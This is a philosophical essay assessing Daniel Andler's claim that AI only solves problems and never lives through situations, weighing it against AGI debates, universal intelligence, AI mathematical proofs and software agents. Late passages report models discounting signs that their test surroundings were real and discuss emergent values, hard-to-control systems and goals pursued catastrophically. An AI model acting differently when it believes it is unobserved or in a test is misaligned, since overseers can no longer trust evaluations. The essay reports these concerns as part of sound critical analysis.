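Andler concludes that trying to make AI systems ever more like human intelligence, and as autonomous as possible, is "incoherent, dangerous and useless" (translated from the French). He considers it incoherent because genuine autonomy, the human kind, is a mystery, and the idea of a machine that has it is unintelligible. It is dangerous because it can lead only to systems that are hard to understand and, by definition, hard to control. It is useless because we would benefit instead from powerful, versatile and docile tools.

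The first two charges, that autonomous machines are impossible and that they are dangerous, can both be true if "autonomy" means original autonomy in the first and derived autonomy in the second. Even if original autonomy is unattainable, pursuing it can be dangerous. Several Chinese emperors probably died from elixirs that were meant to make them immortal. Similarly, engineers who aim at original autonomy may never produce it and still build systems with a great deal of derived autonomy. Andler and Khamassi point out that military robots with very limited cognitive abilities have already injured and even killed people by mistake.

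The charge of incoherence is weaker on its own. If human autonomy is a mystery, we don't understand what produces it, so we have little basis for saying that a machine couldn't have it. Evolution produced autonomous beings without anyone understanding autonomy. "Useless" also needs qualifying, because the maze shows that some freedom to explore can make a tool work. The drawback is that a robot that learns from its mistakes has to be allowed to make some.

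Andler wants engineers to build teams of people and AI systems in which the people keep the leading role by design. He thinks good intentions aren't enough, because habit, laziness and pressure to be productive would lead people to give that role up. He adds a principle of moderation, under which we should use AI only when its advantages far outweigh the foreseeable drawbacks and dangers, and then only systems just powerful enough for the task. He likens this to subsidiarity, the rule that a higher authority should act only where a lower one can't do the job well. For Renaissance Numérique, he compared it to shopping at a pharmacy, where nobody sensible buys all the newest and most expensive medicines in case they come in handy.

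The principle's strictness depends on its wording. Boisseau quotes a version from the end of the book that requires only a positive net contribution, which few people would reject. The version in the introduction requires the benefits to exceed the harms by a large margin, which would rule out many uses that save a little time at a small risk. Neither version includes a procedure for adding up the benefits and harms, and on Andler's view no neutral procedure is possible. People would have to argue about each use, as Claire's family argues about the lunch.

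## Is the difference between AI and human intelligence one of kind?

Andler thinks that AI systems will remain tools, however powerful they become, because solving problems can never amount to intelligence in the human sense. His shorter texts don't set out the argument step by step, but this reconstruction fits them:

1. Human intelligence is dealing well with situations.
2. A situation exists only for a being that lives through it and has a stake in it.
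3. An AI system receives only problems.
4. So getting better at solving problems never adds up to human intelligence.

The first two premises come from Andler's definitions of intelligence and of a situation. For the third, he writes in his English summary of the book that an AI system "only solves problems that human agents put to it".

The argument as stated does not justify the "never" in its conclusion. If premise 3 only describes how people use AI today, future systems might be different. To rule that out, Andler has to add that no AI system lives through anything or has a stake in it. Most of the dispute is about this unstated premise.

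Andler calls the result "incommensurability". Andler and Khamassi attribute this claim to Andler alone and word it cautiously, writing that he "believes he can deduce" it (translated from the French) from the central role of behaviour that doesn't consist of measurable tasks. In geometry, the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both, but they can still be compared, since the diagonal is longer. Similarly, Dumouchel argues in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* that no single scale can measure human and artificial intelligence, but that comparing them may help us understand both.

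Andler himself compares AI with people. Ait Kaikai quotes him as saying that AI still couldn't solve many kinds of problems that people can, while it solved others that people process data too slowly to solve. Incommensurability therefore has to mean that comparing the two as problem solvers, whichever does better, leaves out most of what makes people intelligent, not that every comparison is senseless.

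### Five missing ingredients

If AI lacks something, engineers might try to add it. According to Ait Kaikai, Andler examines five candidates:

- Consciousness, which is so hard to define that nobody has a clear idea of what to add.
- Meaning, or a grasp of what one is doing. Its absence matters most where mistakes are dangerous, as in aircraft and cars.
- Common sense. Translation programs, for example, sometimes choose a word that doesn't fit the context.
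- Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which helps people learn.
- Affects, meaning felt emotions and moods.

Andler at first divides human intelligence into two compartments, one for problems in the strict sense and one for everything else, but he goes on to reject this division. If it held, AI could fill the first compartment and then start on the second. In his English summary, he denies that intelligence resides in any of the components that cognitive science has found, "or combination thereof".

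Part of the reason seems to be that engineers can add an ingredient only as a function. For example, Andler and Khamassi describe reasoning models, language models that divide a problem into parts, check their answers and correct them. This is a kind of metacognition, or thinking about thinking, and it makes the models better at solving problems. Ait Kaikai mentions a similar idea from Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, that emotions could help a machine solve problems. Each addition improves the machine's problem solving without giving it anything to care about.

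But a machine that really felt fear or affection would have something at stake, and the unstated premise would be false of it. The case against adding ingredients therefore works only if nobody can add consciousness and feeling in full, and Andler is less sure of this than his argument requires. When Renaissance Numérique asked him about conscious AI, he answered, "Yes and no. I don't think we can decide." In the same interview, he defined a situation as what happens to a conscious human being. If we can't decide whether a machine could be conscious, we can't decide whether it could be in a situation either, unless the word "human" excludes machines by definition. This supports doubt about whether machines can be in situations, which is a weaker conclusion than the conceptual impossibility that Boisseau finds in the book.

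### Having a situation and handling it well

The argument is about whether an AI system can be in a situation, which is a conceptual question. It doesn't show that AI will always cope worse than people with messy, open-ended circumstances, because whether AI can act as well as a person in them is an empirical question.

Suppose Claire's brother gives a program ten years of family messages and asks what to do about Odile, and the program suggests a quiet lunch before the party. The program has no stake in the family, but its advice is good or bad for the same reasons it would be if Claire had thought of it. Conversely, a machine could have feelings and still be very bad at dealing with people.

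Premise 2, that a situation has to matter to someone, doesn't connect the two claims, because the person it matters to may not be the best at handling it. Judges withdraw from cases in which they have a stake, and people ask friends about their love affairs partly because the friends are calmer. Andler could reply that judges and friends have good judgement because they have lived through situations of their own. That is probably true, but then living is a way of acquiring judgement. We have to look at the results to find out whether there are other ways, such as training on what millions of people have written about their lives.

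### The captain and the autopilot

Andler tries to connect the claims with the argument that there is no perfect substitute. He told Renaissance Numérique that we won't replace an aircraft captain with an AI system tomorrow, even though automatic landings are possible, and that the same goes for chief executives. A substitute may work very well, probably better than a person, but it collapses when something happens that its designers didn't foresee. He calls this "an empirical lesson" and doubts that anyone could find a counterexample. He concludes that no AI system can literally have human intelligence.

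This presumably relates to situations because designers have to turn them into problems in advance. The autopilot handles the problems they thought of, and the captain has to deal with the rest.

An imperfect substitute may still be better overall, however. Suppose human captains crash on 10 of every 10 million flights and an automatic system crashes on 4, 3 of which any competent captain would have prevented. The system is imperfect in Andler's sense, but using it would still mean 6 fewer crashes per 10 million flights. A captain working with the system might do better than either alone, which would support the mixed teams Andler wants, but we would need flight records to know.

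The step from imperfection to a lack of human intelligence is also weak. Captains are imperfect substitutes for one another, since one may land safely in a storm that would have defeated another. Nobody infers that the second captain lacks human intelligence. Narrow jobs also seem to provide counterexamples to the empirical lesson. Electronic calculators replaced rooms full of people doing arithmetic, and they don't need a person as backup. Andler would reply that a multiplication is a problem, not a situation. That is true, but then substitutes are bound to fail only where the work involves situations, so the ersatz argument depends on the distinction between problems and situations that it was supposed to support.

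### Three meanings of AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, defend nearly the opposite view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compare the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Earlier AI systems did only the tasks that engineers had trained them for, but the newer ones could do a task that someone had just described, such as finding "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, like "love" and "hate".

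They argue that once a system has this kind of generality, the rest is a matter of degree. For example, if we test models only on sums with five-digit numbers, small models fail and larger ones suddenly seem to have learned arithmetic. But the improvement is gradual if we include easier sums and give credit for partly correct answers.

They also distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. An empirical critic says that AI built in a certain way won't work, and a system that passes a good test refutes this. A prescriptive critic says that a system must also be made in the right way, whatever tests it passes. They reject prescriptive criticism, and Andler's view that human intelligence can belong only to a human being is a clear case of it. He can answer that no test settles whether someone has handled a situation well, but he still has to explain why reasoned discussion could never favour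 a machine.

Agüera y Arcas has since put the claim in biological terms. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, summarises his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) as arguing that intelligence is prediction and is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. Both he and Andler start from living things, but he focuses on prediction, which machines can also do, while Andler focuses on the stake that living things have in what happens.

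Andler and Khamassi wrote in 2025 that few people would say AI already had general intelligence. But in a *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues conclude that some artificial systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

Andler and Khamassi reply by separating three definitions of AGI:

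- **Measurable tasks.** The system can do any task that involves information, is within human reach, can be set and completed in ordinary language, and has a result whose quality people can quantify.
- **Human level.** The system can do everything that human intelligence can do.
- **Human-like.** The system's intelligence is the same sort of thing as ours, a synthetic intelligence.

Each definition is more demanding than the one before. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim only the first, while much of the industry predicts the second. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, which falls between the two. Andler objects to the second and third.

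The requirement of a measurable result matters most here because it excludes most situations. Andler and Khamassi find support in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure with benchmarks, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work.

So Andler can accept that AGI in the first sense has arrived and still deny that AI has human intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can accept that people are special in other ways, but they warn against confusing this with general intelligence. The remaining dispute is over premise 1.

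### Success across many environments

A well-known rival to premise 1 comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. They score an agent π by adding up its results in every computable environment μ:

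Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments count for more. One with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can compute K in general, so the score is an ideal rather than a usable test.

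These environments are much like situations. Nobody tells the agent the rules or gives it the list of relevant features that Andler's imaginary AI specialist demanded, and its actions affect what happens next. The important difference is that at every step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The question of which behaviour would earn the most reward has a definite answer in principle, so it is a problem in Andler's sense.

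Claire receives no such number. Her feelings don't clearly serve the same purpose, since she might feel relieved after leaving Odile off the list and still have treated her badly. She can also ask herself whether relief is a good guide. This favours premise 1 as an account of what we admire in Claire's conduct.

It doesn't show that Legg and Hutter are describing something other than intelligence. If a nurse moves to a hospital in another country and learns within days how everything runs, we call her intelligent because she can succeed in different surroundings. Andler's account needs some of this flexibility too. A man who arranges his life so that nothing unexpected ever happens may fit his world perfectly, but we wouldn't praise his intelligence for it. Andler's definition mentions adapting to new situations, so it also involves success across a range of situations. Premise 1 seems to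 describe one important thing that people mean by intelligence. If flexible problem solving is another, AI can have a great deal of intelligence without having the kind Andler cares about most.

### Proofs and software agents

Andler and Khamassi's evidence about what AI can do stops in October 2025, and much of it is now out of date. They estimated that language models made errors about 20% of the time on average, though the rate varied enormously with the model and the task. They also cited a question from the philosopher Luciano Floridi that ChatGPT failed to answer: what is the name of the only daughter of Laura's mother? They reported the suspicion that reasoning models only imitate reasoning. If so, they added, these models were no evidence that AI could discover new principles.

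That evidence has since come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is extremely hard. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

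These results fit Andler's distinction, because each conjecture is a precise question with a definite answer, and people had already asked it. Subhash Khot stated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and Andler would say that seeing it was worth stating took the kind of intelligence AI lacks. But the results give his theory little support, because every conjecture is a problem in his sense, so no proof could have counted against the theory.

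Andler's distinction between handling situations and solving problems is harder to apply to software agents. They now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and people rarely give them a precise question. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent that customers keep leaving at the checkout and asks it to fix this. The agent first checks whether the pages are slow and finds that they aren't. It then reads the error logs, notices that discount codes fail on phones, repairs the fault and writes a test for it. The owner never mentioned phones or discounts, so the agent had to decide which features mattered and formulate the problem itself, which is very close to what Andler calls problematising.

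Andler could reply that the owner chose the goal. But a programmer whose boss gave her the same instruction wouldn't have chosen it either, and we wouldn't say she had received only a problem. He could also reply that the shop's survival matters to the owner and not to the agent. This reply is better, but it relies on premise 2 and the unstated premise that AI systems have no stake in anything. Premise 3 therefore adds little support of its own. Agents have made it doubtful that people always do the problematising, and if the premise means instead that the agent has no stake, it repeats the unstated premise.

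Some recent evidence fits Andler's view. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" Perhaps AI speeds up the problem-solving part of the work, while people still have to decide what is worth releasing.

But an ordinary bottleneck could produce the same gap. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast cuts the total to about 77% of what it was, enough for 30% more releases. The remaining time may include judging what users want, but it may also be spent waiting for approval.

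"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that during misconfigured tests, Anthropic's models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. One would expect this sort of mistake from a system with no feel for situations, but people also make it when they believe a real fire alarm is a drill, and a later model might notice the signs. Such evidence bears on how well AI copes in open-ended circumstances. It doesn't settle Andler's conceptual claim, because on his view even a model that noticed everything would have no stake in what happened.

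### Powerful without being human

Andler doesn't conclude that AI is harmless. He told Renaissance Numérique that superintelligence is "a belief born of science fiction", but he is less dismissive in the book. In a passage Ait Kaikai quotes, Andler allows that researchers might, "against all likelihood" (translated from the French), find a revolutionary idea for an AI unrelated to human ways of thinking.

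Andler and Khamassi expect what they call super-powerful AI, which would far exceed today's systems without passing through a human stage. It would be a "strange" intelligence, which we would recognise because it gave us correct answers we couldn't have found ourselves, by means we couldn't imagine. They think it would probably astonish us the way the abilities of octopuses and migratory birds do.

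The proofs of 2026 come close to this description, but mathematicians can check a proof however strange its origin. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a version that a computer program can verify line by line. No such check exists for the public policies that Andler fears people would trust blindly. He told Forestier that we might end up handing AI systems whole areas of a country's activity, perhaps even nuclear deterrence. Luck or conditions that nobody had noticed might explain much of the systems' past success, and people could lose the skills they would need to take over again.

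Andler also doubts that designers can control a very complex system in advance, because its "values" are almost emergent properties, which arise from the whole system and can't simply be set. Still, he and Khamassi think the fear that super-powerful systems will enslave or exterminate us is exaggerated. They say such scenarios assume that a machine could have original autonomy, which is hard to make sense of.

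This rules out only one route to disaster. As Huang stresses in his review, Andler thinks the danger may come less from a malicious revolt than from AI's lack of human common sense. A system might achieve the goal we gave it in a way no person would have considered, with catastrophic results. It could do this without any stake in the outcome, so Andler's argument that AI is never in a situation does not rule out this danger.
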